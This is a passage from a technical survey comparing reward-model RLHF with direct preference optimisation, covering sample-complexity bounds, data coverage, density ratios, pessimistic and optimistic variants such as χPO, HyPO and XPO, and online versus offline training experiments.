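The paper's experiment on data efficiency bears on that claim because it used no sparsity penalty. Each run started from the same GPT-2 model and trained either a reward model with a scalar head or a DPO policy on between 1,000 and 9,000 preference pairs. One set of runs used labels for which response was safer, and the other used labels for which was better overall. As the number of pairs fell, the explicit reward model outperformed DPO's implicit one on both kinds of label. This would be expected if training favours simple rewards, but the two models also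 differ in architecture, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations. The hyperparameters were not tuned extensively, and the reward model trained for six epochs instead of three on the largest set of safety labels.

### Reward dimension and policy dimension

*Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) is an earlier comparison that gives bounds in terms of the number of weights in each model. It treats the whole response as a single action. The reward is a weighted sum of d_R features of the prompt and response, and the policy's logit for each response is a weighted sum of d_P features. The paper measures a policy by how far its expected true reward falls short of the best possible, without subtracting a KL penalty.

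If both models can represent the truth and optimisation is exact, the shortfall contains a statistical term of order

√(d_R / n) for the two-step route

d_P / (βn) for DPO

up to logarithms and to factors that depend on how well the data cover the features. Both routes also have a bias term, because a KL penalty keeps the policy away from the one with the highest reward.

The proof for the two-step route starts from known bounds on maximum-likelihood estimates of the reward weights, then converts an error in the weights into a loss of reward. The proof for DPO uses the fact that the true reward is β times a log-ratio, so the shortfall in the KL-penalised objective can be written in terms of the policy's weights. Near the optimum, the shortfall is proportional to the square of the error in these weights, so n appears without a square root. The lower bound comes from an example in which the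 shortfall also grows at least as fast as the square of the error.

A smaller β reduces DPO's bias but increases its statistical term. Nika and colleagues find the best balance when β is of order √(d_P/n), which makes DPO's shortfall the same order. The shortfalls of the two methods then have the same form, so the number of pairs each needs for a given shortfall is proportional to its number of weights. If the reward has 100 features and the policy has 10,000, reaching a shortfall of 0.1 takes 10,000 pairs for the two-step route and a million for DPO, again ignoring constants.

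This is the clearest statement of how much a simpler reward could save, but it assumes the gap between d_P and d_R. The DPO theorem requires the policy's features to express every reward in the reward class, so d_P cannot be below d_R unless some features are redundant, but the two can be equal. Nika and colleagues acknowledge that the two dimensions may be similar when a response is a single action. They argue that the gap is likely to be wider in tasks with many steps, and they extend the bounds to sequential tasks in which actions have predictable effects, as in text generation. The extension replaces the policy's features with features of how often the policy visits each state and takes each action, but it still takes the number of features as given.

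When the two sets of features are the same, the two routes fit the same function to the same choices. At the same β they also return the same policy, provided that the reference policy belongs to the policy class and no limit on the weights prevents this. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* also notes that there is no difference in sample complexity in this linear setting. The bounds can therefore be misleading. With 100 features, β = 0.05 and a million pairs, the expressions are 0.01 for the two-step route and 0.002 for DPO, and Nika and colleagues conclude that DPO does better on large samples. But a gap between the bounds can reflect only the methods of proof or a different choice of β. For example, the two-step route, unlike DPO, can set β to zero, which removes its bias.

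Nika and colleagues also conclude that the two-step route does better when there are fewer pairs than weights, as is usual for language models, but ignoring constants, neither bound is informative in that range. Rewards in their setting lie between 0 and 1, so no policy can fall short by more than 1, while √(d_R/n) exceeds 1 whenever n is below d_R. The DPO theorem also requires a large sample. Networks with billions of weights do learn from tens of thousands of preference pairs, so the number of weights is a poor measure of what they have to learn.

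Nika and colleagues also consider a true reward that is not linear in the features. If the best linear reward is wrong by up to ε on some response, the bound for the two-step route includes an extra 2ε that does not shrink with more data. DPO can avoid this term by reducing β as the sample grows, as long as its policy class contains the soft-optimal policy. This agrees with the three-response example in which only the reward model was restricted.

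### Correct demonstrations

In supervised fine-tuning, where the data are demonstrations instead of preference pairs, a small reward class can be useful for another reason. A question may have a huge number of correct answers, and a learner that only has to give one of them doesn't need to learn how a particular demonstrator chooses among them.

Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, study this setting with a finite class R of reward functions, each of which marks every answer as correct or incorrect. The demonstrator always gives a correct answer but may choose among the correct ones in any way, so the number of possible demonstrators is enormous even if R is tiny. For example, if there are 100 questions with ten correct answers each, and the demonstrator picks uniformly at random from some subset of the correct answers to each question, there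 are about 10³⁰¹ such policies for a single reward function.

Maximum likelihood can fail in this setting even with only two reward functions. Suppose every question has two possible answers, 0 and 1. One reward function accepts only 0, and the other accepts both. If the first is the true one, every demonstration is a 0, which is consistent with both. Among all policies that are always correct under one of the two functions, a maximum-likelihood policy will answer 0 on questions in the demonstrations, but it may answer 1 on new questions, since the second function accepts either answer. If most questions are new, such a policy can be wrong nearly all the time. Other maximum-likelihood policies would do well, but they have the same likelihood, so it can't be used to choose between them.

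One could reduce the policy class to one policy for each reward function, which chooses uniformly at random among the answers that function accepts. This can also fail. For example, suppose a question has 20 possible answers, of which the true reward function accepts 11 and a false one accepts 10. Both accept just one of the same answers, and the demonstrator always gives that answer. The true reward's policy gives it with probability 1/11 and the false reward's policy with probability 1/10. However many demonstrations it receives, maximum likelihood therefore selects the false reward's policy, which is correct only 10% of the time.

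Joshi and colleagues give a different learner that makes few mistakes. It first gives each reward function in R a weight of 1, then handles the questions one at a time.

1. It gives the answer for which the reward functions that accept it have the largest total weight.

2. It is then shown a correct answer, without being told whether its own was correct, and permanently discards every reward function that rejects the demonstrated answer.

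3. It doubles the weight of every reward function that accepts the demonstrated answer but rejects its own.

The learner makes at most log₂|R| mistakes. It gives the answer with the most support, so the reward functions that accept only the demonstrated answer weigh no more in total than those that accept only the learner's answer. The first group's weight doubles and the second group is discarded, so the total weight never rises above its starting value of |R|. The true reward function is never discarded, and its weight doubles at each mistake, reaching 2^M after M mistakes. Since 2^M ≤ |R|, a class of 1,024 reward functions allows at most ten mistakes. An unweighted majority vote among the remaining functions could make a number of mistakes proportional to |R|.

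On random questions, this learner needs a number of demonstrations that grows only with log|R|, regardless of how many answers are correct. The result also covers small policy classes when the demonstrator is always correct. Each policy defines a reward function that accepts any answer the policy might write, so a class of N policies gives at most N reward functions. However, a small set of reward functions does not imply a small policy class, as the two-reward examples show.

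This strongly supports the claim that learning what counts as a good answer can be easier than learning how someone produces one. It gives less support to the two-step route of learning one reward function and then optimising it. In the example with answers 0 and 1, a learner taking that route could pick the consistent reward function that accepts both answers, and reinforcement learning might then settle on 1. The successful learner takes a vote among the verifiers instead of choosing one. A preference pair would also remove the difficulty, because if people consistently chose 0 over 1, the reward function that scores them equally would fit badly. DPO would also learn from that pair.

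### Expert solutions and reward labels

*Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of training models that solve problems by writing long chains of reasoning. Verifier-free training imitates n correct solutions from an expert. Verifier-based training uses no expert solutions, only n attempts by the starting model, labelled for correctness.

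Each attempt can use up to H tokens. The reward is zero at each token until the model reaches a correct solution and one at every token from then on. If H is 10,000, an attempt that reaches a correct solution after 6,000 tokens gets a total reward of about 4,000, so shorter correct solutions get more reward.

The theorem requires the starting model to have two properties, which Setlur and colleagues call heterogeneity and anti-concentration. Heterogeneity means that the model's attempts at the same problem earn widely varying rewards. Anti-concentration means that the model has a reasonable chance of producing attempts somewhat better than its own average. Under these conditions, any verifier-free method can fall short by order H/√n in the worst case, while a simple verifier-based method falls short by at most order H/n. For H = n = 10,000, these expressions are 100 and 1. If n grows in proportion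 to H, the gap grows as √H.

Diversity explains both bounds. An expert that is not too different from the starting model will sometimes solve a problem quickly and sometimes slowly, and an imitator has to learn this mixture from a limited number of solutions. The more the rewards vary, the more reward an imitator can lose through an error. A learner with labels benefits from the same variation because it can compare good attempts with poor ones and shift probability towards the good ones. Anti-concentration ensures that there are enough good attempts to find.

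Setlur and colleagues support the theory with experiments on mathematical problems. In Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, verifier-free training did worse when the starting model was more heterogeneous, and the gap between verifier-free and verifier-based methods grew with the token budget. A simple search with a verifier also beat S1, a model trained on reasoning traces, across a range of token budgets.

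The paper does not assume that verification is easier to learn than generation. The verifier's advantage comes from labels on the model's own attempts, which include information about failures that a set of correct solutions does not. This makes the result hard to apply to DPO, because DPO also learns from rejected responses, often written by the same model.

### Which results apply to preference pairs

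| Result | Training data | Assumption about the classes | Source of the advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, unlimited data | Preference pairs | One or both may lack the truth | What each network can represent |
| The same paper, sparse reward | Preference pairs | Equal number of weights, and both contain the truth | A penalty that favours sparse rewards |
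| Nika and colleagues | Preference pairs | Rewards may have fewer features than policies | Fewer weights to estimate |
| Joshi and colleagues | Correct demonstrations | Small reward class, any correct demonstrator | No need to imitate the demonstrator |
| Setlur and colleagues | Expert solutions or labelled attempts | No assumption that verification is easier | Labels on the model's own attempts |

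Joshi and colleagues assume a small reward class, and the saving in Nika and colleagues' bounds depends on the reward having fewer features. Neither assumption fits the case Swamy and colleagues set out to explain, where the reward model is at least as large as the policy and both learn from the same preference pairs.

Of these results, only the sparse-reward theorem shows a statistical advantage in that case. The advantage comes from a penalty that selects simple rewards, and without the penalty the two fits coincide. A bias towards simple rewards could therefore greatly reduce the number of preference pairs needed, perhaps by a factor of ten in the example with 10,000 weights.

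## Coverage by the preference data and by the starting policy

The sparse-reward theorem limits a reward model's average error on the training pairs. But a trained policy may produce responses that are rare or absent in those pairs, and reinforcement learning moves it towards the responses with the highest learned scores, including any that the reward model scores too highly. How much the policy loses depends on coverage, which is how much probability the data distribution gives to the responses that matter. Coverage offers another explanation for the advantage of online RLHF, even if verifiers are no simpler than generators.

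### Density ratios

Let μ be the distribution that produced the responses in the preference pairs. The density ratio of a policy π at a response y is π(y|x)/μ(y|x). If the ratio is 50, the policy writes y 50 times as often as the source of the data does. Most theorems assume that the reference policy wrote the compared responses, so μ = π_ref. They then use either the policy's largest ratio or its average ratio over its own responses:

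C_max(π) = max π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), over all responses y

C_avg(π) = E[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)], with y drawn from π

Low values mean good coverage. The average ratio links a reward model's error on the data to its error on what the policy writes. Let e(x, y) be the error. Averaging |e| over the policy's responses is the same as averaging (π/π_ref) · |e| over the reference policy's responses, so the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

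E_π|e| ≤ √(C_avg(π) · E_ref[e²])

Suppose the reward model's mean squared error on reference responses is 0.01. For a policy with an average ratio of 2, the average error is at most about 0.14. For a policy that always writes the same response, one with a reference probability of 0.001, the ratio is 1,000 and the limit rises to about 3.2. The reward model reaches that limit if all of its error is on that response.

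Theorems differ in which policies they require to have low ratios. All-policy coverage, also called global coverage, requires low ratios for every policy. KL-ball coverage, also called local coverage, requires them only for policies within a given KL divergence of the reference. Single-policy coverage requires them for just one good policy.

To compare these conditions, we can add a fourth response, D, to the toy case in which A beat B and B beat C by three votes to one. D is actually as poor as C, but nobody compares it with anything. The reference probabilities of A, B, C and D are 0.2, 0.3, 0.499 and 0.001, and β is 1.

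| Condition | Policies that need low ratios | Largest ratio in the example |
|---|---|---|
| All-policy coverage | Every policy | 1,000 |
| KL-ball coverage | Policies within 0.4 nats of the reference | about 107 |
| Single-policy coverage | The soft-optimal policy | 2.8 |

The policy that always writes D has the ratio of 1,000. The soft-optimal policy has a KL divergence of only 0.38 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) from the reference, but another policy at about that distance gives D a probability of 10.7%. A KL ball can therefore contain policies that the data cover far less well than the one we want.

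### A response that nobody compared

D occurs in no comparison, so it can have any probability without changing the DPO loss, as long as A, B and C keep their proportions. The last column of the table shows a policy that fits the votes as well as any policy can.

| Response | Reference policy | Exact RLHF with D overrated | A policy with minimal DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.200 | 0.561 | 0.0056 |
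| B | 0.300 | 0.281 | 0.0028 |
| C | 0.499 | 0.156 | 0.0016 |
| D | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.990 |
| KL divergence from the reference | 0 | 0.38 | 6.8 |

The votes don't constrain D's score in a reward model either. Suppose the reward model makes a bad mistake and scores D as highly as A. The soft-optimal policy then gives D a weight of 0.001 × 9 out of a total of 3.208, or about 0.3%. Even a score of 5, well above A's 2.2, would raise D only to 4.4%. To bring D to 99%, the reward model would have to score it 12.7, which implies odds of 35,000 to 1 that people would choose D over A.

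RLHF is safer here because reward models normally produce scores in a modest range, while DPO's implicit reward is not limited in this way. When D has a probability of 99%, its implicit reward exceeds A's by 10.5, and the DPO loss does not penalise this gap.

Such a policy can have minimal loss, but training does not necessarily produce it. If each response had its own logit, plain gradient descent from the reference policy would never change D's logit, and D's probability would end at about 0.09%. In a real network, responses share parameters, so an update on A and B can also change D's logit.

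### The separation between DPO and RLHF

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) proved this difference formally in *The Importance of Online Data*. They measure a policy's value by the KL-penalised objective under the true reward. They assume that both routes learn equally well on the data, in that the learned reward's mean squared error on reference responses is at most ε for each. For DPO, the learned reward is the implicit one.

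Their negative result is that if the reference policy gives some response zero probability, a policy can satisfy DPO's accuracy condition and still have a value of minus infinity. The proof uses three responses, and the reference policy gives nonzero probability to only two of them. With β = 1, multiplying both of the soft-optimal policy's nonzero probabilities by e^(−0.1), or about 0.905, lowers both implicit rewards by 0.1, so the mean squared error is 0.01. The remaining 9.5% probability must go to the third response, which makes the KL divergence infinite. Because both implicit rewards fall by the same amount, comparing them could not reveal the problem.

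The infinity arises because the reference policy gives a response zero probability. A language model gives every token some probability, so this does not happen in practice, and some definitions of DPO exclude policies that write what the reference never would. But the problem remains when the probability is merely small. In the four-response case, the policy that gives D 99% has a value of −6.8, compared with 0.77 for the reference policy and 1.16 for the best policy. Exact RLHF, even with D overrated, falls only 0.004 short of the best value.

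Song and colleagues also prove upper bounds on how far DPO and RLHF fall short of the best value. If global coverage holds with a largest ratio of C_glo, DPO's shortfall is at most order C_glo · √ε. If the reward model's scores lie between −R and R, RLHF's shortfall is at most order C_KL · √ε, where C_KL is the largest ratio in a KL ball of radius 2R/β. The ball contains only some of the policies, so C_KL is never larger than C_glo.

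The trained policy does at least as well on the learned objective as the reference policy, which has no KL penalty. The trained policy's penalty, β · KL, therefore cannot exceed its improvement in the learned score. Scores lie between −R and R, so that improvement is at most 2R, which gives a KL radius of 2R/β.

This radius can be large in practice. With scores between −1 and 1 and β = 0.05, it is 40 nats, and a ball of that size can contain policies with very large ratios. Song and colleagues acknowledge that a limited KL divergence can still allow exponentially large ratios, and they conjecture that single-policy coverage is not enough for RLHF with a KL penalty.

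The comparison also depends on assuming bounded scores for RLHF but not for DPO. Song and colleagues defend this on practical grounds, because developers routinely clip or normalise rewards during reinforcement learning, whereas a policy's log-ratios have no equally natural limit. They show that DPO would have the same guarantee as RLHF if one first removed every policy more than 2R/β from the reference. This difference in assumptions explains how the separation can be consistent with the equivalence theorems. If the reward class matched the implicit rewards of an unrestricted policy class, a reward model could also give D a score of 12.7, and reinforcement learning would then produce the same bad policy as DPO.

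### Hybrid preference optimisation

Nobody can check every policy's KL divergence in advance, so Song and colleagues add a penalty to DPO instead. Hybrid preference optimisation, or HyPO, maximises

log-likelihood of the recorded choices under DPO − λ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Estimating this penalty requires fresh responses from the current policy, but not labels for them or a reward model. In the four-response case, a very small λ would select the policy closest to the reference among those that fit the votes best. That policy gives D a probability of about 0.15%.

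HyPO uses the policy's own responses to control its distance from the reference but, unlike online RLHF, gets no feedback on their quality. On summaries of forum posts, with GPT-4 as the judge, a model with 1.4 billion parameters had a win rate of 46.4% with HyPO and 42.2% with DPO. At 2.8 billion parameters, the figures were 50.5% and 44.4%. The KL divergence was also lower with HyPO, at 27 compared with 45 for DPO in the smaller model and 49 compared with 69 in the larger one.

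Song and colleagues also trained the last four layers of Llama 3 8B Instruct on general chat data. On AlpacaEval 2.0, an automated comparison of chat responses, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 26.0% to 28.4% with DPO and to 30.7% with HyPO. On MT-Bench, another chat benchmark, the score fell from 8.10 to 7.75 with DPO but only to 8.09 with HyPO. Controlling the KL divergence on fresh samples therefore recovers some of the performance that DPO loses, although HyPO's win rate on summaries was still below PPO's.

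### Pessimism with a chi-squared penalty

A learner that cannot collect more comparisons can still guard against errors on poorly covered responses by evaluating each policy by the worst result that is plausible given the data. This is called pessimism in offline reinforcement learning. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argue that a KL penalty is too weak for this purpose. The penalty grows with the logarithm of the density ratio, so it is only twice as large for a ratio of 10,000 as for a ratio of 100. The limit on the reward error grows with the square root of the average ratio, so it is ten times as large for an average of 10,000 as for an average of 100.

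Their penalty uses the chi-squared divergence, which measures the average ratio directly:

D_χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = (C_avg(π) − 1)/2

The method, χPO, changes one function in the DPO loss:

L_χPO(π) = −Σ log σ(clip[β · φ(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β · φ(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x))]), where φ(z) = z + log z

DPO uses log z alone, and the chi-squared penalty adds the z term. The logarithm is still needed because a pure chi-squared penalty can reduce a probability to exactly zero, and policies can then no longer be substituted for rewards. The clip keeps the difference within the largest range that the true rewards could produce.

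If rewards lie between 0 and R, the best policy under the combined penalty has a density ratio of at most order 1 + R/β, whereas a KL penalty alone allows a ratio of up to exp(R/β). With R = 1 and β = 0.05, 1 + R/β is 21 and exp(R/β) is about 490 million.

The new function does not by itself exclude the policy that gives D a probability of 99%, because D still occurs in no comparison and the remaining 1% can still be divided among A, B and C to fit the votes. The guarantee also assumes that no two implicit rewards differ by more than some limit V. At 99%, D's implicit reward would be 997 with χPO but 6.9 with DPO. A moderate V therefore excludes the bad policy under χPO but might not under DPO.

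### An example with two reward functions

Huang and colleagues give an example in which a KL penalty fails even though the learner only has to choose between two reward functions. The reference policy assigns a probability of 50% to a safe response with a true reward of 0.5, 49% to a poor response with a reward of 0, and 0.5% to each of two rare responses, U and V. The learner knows that one of the rare responses has a reward of 1 and the other a reward of 0, but not which.

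Suppose U is the good one and there are 100 preference pairs. There is about a 13% chance that neither U nor V appears in any pair. Both reward functions then fit the data equally well, and the learner may choose the wrong one. If it does, exact optimisation with a KL penalty and β = 0.1 gives V a probability of about 60% and the safe response 40%, so the true expected reward is 0.20. The safe response becomes less likely than it was under the reference policy, even though it beat the poor response in most comparisons. With the same mistaken reward and β, the combined penalty gives the safe response 93% and V only 3%, so the true expected reward is 0.47.

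A larger β would help the KL version, but even the best β leaves it about 0.08 short of always giving the safe response. A weak penalty allows too much probability on V, and a strong one keeps too much on the poor response.

In this example, DPO searches only policies that are soft-optimal for one of the two rewards, so it gives the same result as the two-step route, as in the restricted-class theorem. The two-step route has no protection here, because a reward can overrate V by giving it a score of only 1, well within the normal range. The example also shows that restricting a learner to a very short list of verifiers does not make up for missing data.

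### The guarantee and its limits

Let Π be a finite class of policies that contains the best policy under the combined penalty. Compare χPO's policy with any policy π\*. With n pairs and a suitable β, its expected true reward falls short of π\*'s by at most order

V · e^(2R) · √(C_avg(π\*) · ln(|Π|/δ) / n)

with probability at least 1 − δ. The bound depends only on how well the data cover π\*, so χPO competes with the best policy that the data cover well. For DPO, the corresponding bounds depend on the worst-covered policy in the class.

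The proof has two steps. First, the fitted implicit reward is accurate on reference responses, by a standard argument for maximum likelihood. Second, the trained policy is optimal for its own implicit reward under the combined penalty, so any extra error from moving away from the reference is weighed against a penalty that grows faster than the error.

Some of the conditions are demanding. The factor e^(2R), which comes from the Bradley-Terry model, is about 22,000 when R = 5. The best β depends on the coverage of π\*, which the developer does not know. Choosing β without it gives a bound that grows with C_avg(π\*) instead of its square root. The guarantee also relies on the Bradley-Terry model. If preferences can be cyclic, so that people choose A over B, B over C and C over A, a natural goal is a policy that no other policy beats on average. Huang and colleagues prove that data covering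 one such policy are not enough to find one, even with unlimited data and only two candidate preference models, because the data must also cover the policies that might beat it.

Several groups, including Fisch and colleagues, had proposed a simpler form of pessimism that keeps the probability of typical reference responses high. Huang and colleagues show that this can also fail in their example, and that its existing guarantees require the policy class to be convex, which language-model policy classes are not.

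Huang and colleagues tested χPO on summaries of forum posts with a model of 1 billion parameters.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

χPO was far more robust when training continued for too long or the penalty was weak. At the standard setting, in the first row, the difference was within the noise. If poor coverage were the main weakness of well-tuned DPO on this task, one would expect pessimism to help more than that.

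### Finding good responses by sampling

The reinforcement-learning step of RLHF has its own coverage requirement. There are about 10²⁴⁹ possible responses of 53 tokens, so training has to find high-scoring ones by sampling from the policy, which starts out as the reference policy.

Rejection sampling illustrates how the computation needed depends on coverage. To sample from the soft-optimal policy, it draws responses from the reference policy and keeps each with a probability proportional to exp(r/β), scaled so that the highest-scoring response is always kept. Each kept response takes C_max(π\*) draws on average, where π\* is now the soft-optimal policy. This is 2.8 draws in the four-response case, but if scores range from 0 to 1 and β is 0.05, it can be as high as e²⁰, or about 490 million.

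In *The Coverage Principle*, Block and colleagues (2025) define coverage by the starting policy as the probability that a pre-trained model gives to high-quality responses. They describe it as necessary and sufficient for later training and best-of-N sampling to succeed. If good responses have a total probability of 1%, for example, 25 samples include at least one 22% of the time, and 300 samples do so 95% of the time.

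Developers usually judge pre-training by cross-entropy, the average negative log-probability of the correct next token, but this can be a poor predictor of later performance. Block and colleagues show that next-token prediction also tends to produce good coverage. Coverage generalises faster than cross-entropy because its error does not depend in the same way on quantities such as the length of the text. This is a reason to expect a capable base model to write good responses at least occasionally, as reinforcement learning requires.

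### Exploration with new labels

If the starting policy almost never writes a good response, training on its own samples can take a very long time. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, prove this for a version of online DPO in which people or a stronger model label each new pair. For any β below about 0.087, even with only two possible responses, there is a reference policy for which online DPO can remain at least 1/8 below the best value for ½ · exp(1/(8β)) rounds. At β = 0.01 that is about 134,000 rounds. The reference policy gives the better response so little probability that it may never be sampled.

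The same failure affects offline DPO. Xie and colleagues distinguish it from the lack of samples from the current policy, which is the usual explanation for DPO's weakness. The method here has such samples and still fails.

Their remedy, XPO, adds one term to the loss:

α · Σ log π(y′), summed over responses y′ drawn from the reference policy

Minimising this term lowers the probability of responses that the reference policy already writes, and so raises the probability of others. Reinforcement learning theorists call this optimism. The learner tries an uncertain response because it will either be good or provide useful information. Each new pair contains one response from the current policy and one from the reference. The form of pessimism that Huang and colleagues criticise uses nearly the same term with the opposite sign. Optimism makes sense if somebody can label the new responses, and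 otherwise pessimism does.

XPO's guarantee depends on coverability instead of coverage by the reference policy. Coverability is the largest ratio over all policies in the class when the data come from the distribution that makes this largest ratio as small as possible. In the four-response case, that distribution gives each response 25%, so coverability is at most 4, while the reference policy's global coverage is 1,000. XPO needs on the order of coverability · ln|Π|/ε² rounds to reach a shortfall of ε, ignoring other logarithmic factors and factors that depend on the reward range. In a preliminary experiment, it matched other versions of online DPO while using much less preference data.

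This result does not directly explain the advantage of online RLHF, where the reward model labels the new responses. An optimistic policy would favour unfamiliar responses, for which the reward model's scores are least reliable.

### Computation and the starting policy

XPO's extra term makes the loss non-convex, so training may not find the minimum. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, ask how much of this difficulty is unavoidable. They count requests for a reward, which a person or a proof checker might supply, separately from samples drawn from the model. They analyse policies formed by multiplying the reference probabilities by the exponential of a weighted sum of d features.

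They prove that good coverage by the starting policy is unnecessary for keeping the number of reward requests low, but necessary for keeping the number of samples low. With rewards in a range of 1 and enough features, any algorithm must either request rewards for at least an eighth of all possible responses or draw a number of samples of order

min{C_max(π\*), e^(1/(2β))}

In the proof, only one of many responses is good. The algorithm can sample from the reference policy until that response appears, or search the possible weights for a policy that produces it often, which takes exponentially many attempts.

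Although a learned reward model makes it easy to request rewards in online RLHF, the lower bound means that it doesn't make good responses easier to find. If the starting policy covers those responses poorly, even a perfect verifier may be of little use.

Foster and colleagues also give an algorithm, SpannerSampling, that keeps the numbers of reward requests and samples close to their minimum. It first draws many pairs of responses from the reference policy and requests rewards only when a pair differs in a direction that earlier pairs did not cover. It then alternates between fitting a reward model and drawing new responses by rejection sampling, ignoring the learned reward wherever the first phase provided too little information. The number of reward requests grows with d² and doesn't depend on coverage. The number of samples is proportional to C_max(π\*) times other factors.

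An algorithm is proper in this setting if each response it submits for a reward is a sample from a policy in the class. Online DPO and XPO are proper, but SpannerSampling is improper because it filters samples before using them. Under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, no proper algorithm can both run in polynomial time and keep the number of reward requests low. The proof reduces a hard problem about DNF formulas to the search for a useful policy. As with learning three-term DNF, allowing improper algorithms saves computation.

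This use of "proper" concerns how an algorithm collects data, not which policies it can return. The hardness result therefore doesn't contradict the proper-learning hypothesis, but it shows that restricting a learner to a natural class of policies can make exploration harder.

Searching token by token can take much less computation. If a policy gives each of 53 tokens twice its reference probability, its ratio is 2 for each token but 2⁵³, or about 9 × 10¹⁵, for the whole response. Foster and colleagues describe an algorithm whose computation depends on the ratio per token. It works backwards from the last token and collects informative partial responses.

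The more efficient search requires the optimal policy's token logits to be linear in the features, apart from a shift that does not depend on the token. Even if the reward for whole responses is linear, the logits may not be, because they are soft Q-values. The condition can therefore fail in the case Swamy and colleagues focus on, where the verifier is simple but the generator is not.

### Coverage and the size of the class

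Song and colleagues bound the shortfall by a coverage ratio multiplied by √ε. They assume the same ε for both routes, so the bounds differ only in the ratio. The proper-learning hypothesis concerns ε. If training favours simple rewards, a reward model reaches a lower ε with the same number of preference pairs, whatever the coverage ratio.

Huang and colleagues' guarantee contains both factors. Solving it for n, the number of pairs, gives an expression of order C · ln|Π|/ε², where C is the average ratio of the comparison policy and ε is now the shortfall. If Π contains only policies that are optimal, under the combined penalty, for some reward in a class R, the number of reward functions replaces the number of policies. Such a Π is the verifier-optimal class with a different penalty. With a shortfall of 0.1 and all other factors ignored, the expression gives the following numbers of pairs.

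| | Ten candidate rewards | 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidate rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Average ratio of 2 | 460 | 139,000 |
| Average ratio of 1,000 | 230,000 | 69 million |

Either factor alone can raise the requirement several hundredfold. An advantage for online RLHF could therefore come from a shorter effective list of candidates, keeping the policy where the data are informative, or both.

The two factors can also interact, because a restricted class determines what we can infer from comparisons about responses that nobody compared. Song and colleagues illustrate this with three responses that have features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1). If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, comparing the first two responses is enough to determine how the third ranks. (The printed weights, 10 and 1, make the third response the worst, but the example works as intended if they are reversed.) With weights 1 and 10,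 a uniform reference policy and β = 1, the soft-optimal policy gives the third response a probability of 99%, although that response never occurs in the data. Both DPO and RLHF can find this policy, which lowers the probability of both compared responses.

Song and colleagues confirmed the effect in a simulation with 100 responses, each described by 16 features. The 10,000 pairs covered only 50 of the responses, and the best response was not among them. Both DPO and online reinforcement learning still raised that response's probability. Another simulation used 500 responses that had nothing in common, with pairs covering half of them. DPO raised the average probability of the unseen half without any evidence about its quality.

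A density ratio counts the unseen response as uncovered in both simulations, so it can greatly overstate the problem for a network that generalises well. It can't measure how a particular network extends its scores to new text, and a reward model and a policy trained on the same pairs may do this differently.

If coverage is the main cause of the gap, the gap should shrink when the preference pairs include a broader range of responses, or when a direct method controls its KL divergence on its own samples. If the cause is a bias towards simple verifiers, some of the gap should remain after both changes, and it should disappear on tasks where a good response is no harder to write than to recognise.

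## Tests of the hypothesis on summarisation

Swamy and colleagues tested the proper-learning hypothesis on one task, summarising forum posts. In one set of experiments, they changed the conditions that rival explanations depend on, to see whether online DPO would keep its advantage over offline DPO. In another, they set up two tasks on which a good response should be no harder to write than to recognise, to see whether the advantage would disappear. Several of the rival explanations came from comparisons that other groups published in 2024.

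### Comparisons from 2024

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, asked why successful products such as ChatGPT and Claude relied on PPO with a reward model while DPO led many academic benchmarks. They found that PPO's results depended heavily on implementation details, including large batches and a reference policy that slowly follows the trained one. With these in place, PPO beat DPO on every task they tried, from dialogue to competition programming. On the CodeContest programming problems, their 34-billion-parameter PPO model solved 22.4% when it could write 1,000 programs per problem and submit ten. AlphaCode, an earlier system with 41 billion parameters, had solved 16.4%.

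They also gave an early version of the coverage argument, that DPO can move probability to responses that don't appear in any comparison. In a simulation with eight prompts and eight responses, DPO raised the probability of one such response from 0.11 to 0.23, while PPO kept the uncovered responses unlikely. But comparing PPO with DPO changes the loss as well as the training data, so it can't isolate the effect of a reward model. In programming, the reward need not come from preference pairs, because one can run a program to see whether it works.

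Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, removed the difference in loss by using IPO for both online and offline training. IPO is a relative of DPO that pushes the difference between the winner's and loser's log-ratios towards a fixed target. Online training used the policy's own responses, ranked by a preference model trained on the same pairs that offline training used. A separate "golden" preference model stood in for human judgement. On all four datasets, which covered summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and chatbot comparisons, online training reached a higher peak and generally did better at the same KL divergence from the starting model. If anything, the comparison favoured offline training, because its results came from many hyperparameter settings and the online results from just one.

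Tang and colleagues then tested five explanations for the gap: that the online data were more varied, that the offline responses were of poor quality, that offline policies were inaccurate classifiers, that contrasting winners with losers was the problem, and that the policies were too small. None was convincing. Offline training produced policies that were better at picking the winner of a pair but worse at writing responses. Offline data did help when they resembled the starting policy's own output. Tang and colleagues concluded that sampling from the current policy is pivotal.

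*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) gives a related account. It groups methods that sample from the current policy with methods that lower the probability of bad responses, because both tend to concentrate probability on the best responses instead of spreading it over everything in the data. Offline DPO already lowers the probability of losing responses, so on this account online DPO adds sampling from the current policy.

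### Online and offline DPO with the same loss

Swamy and colleagues used open models from the Pythia family, with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters. They first fine-tuned each model on about 117,000 summaries written by people. They then trained both the offline DPO policy and the explicit reward model from this supervised model, each for one pass over the 92,900 preference pairs.

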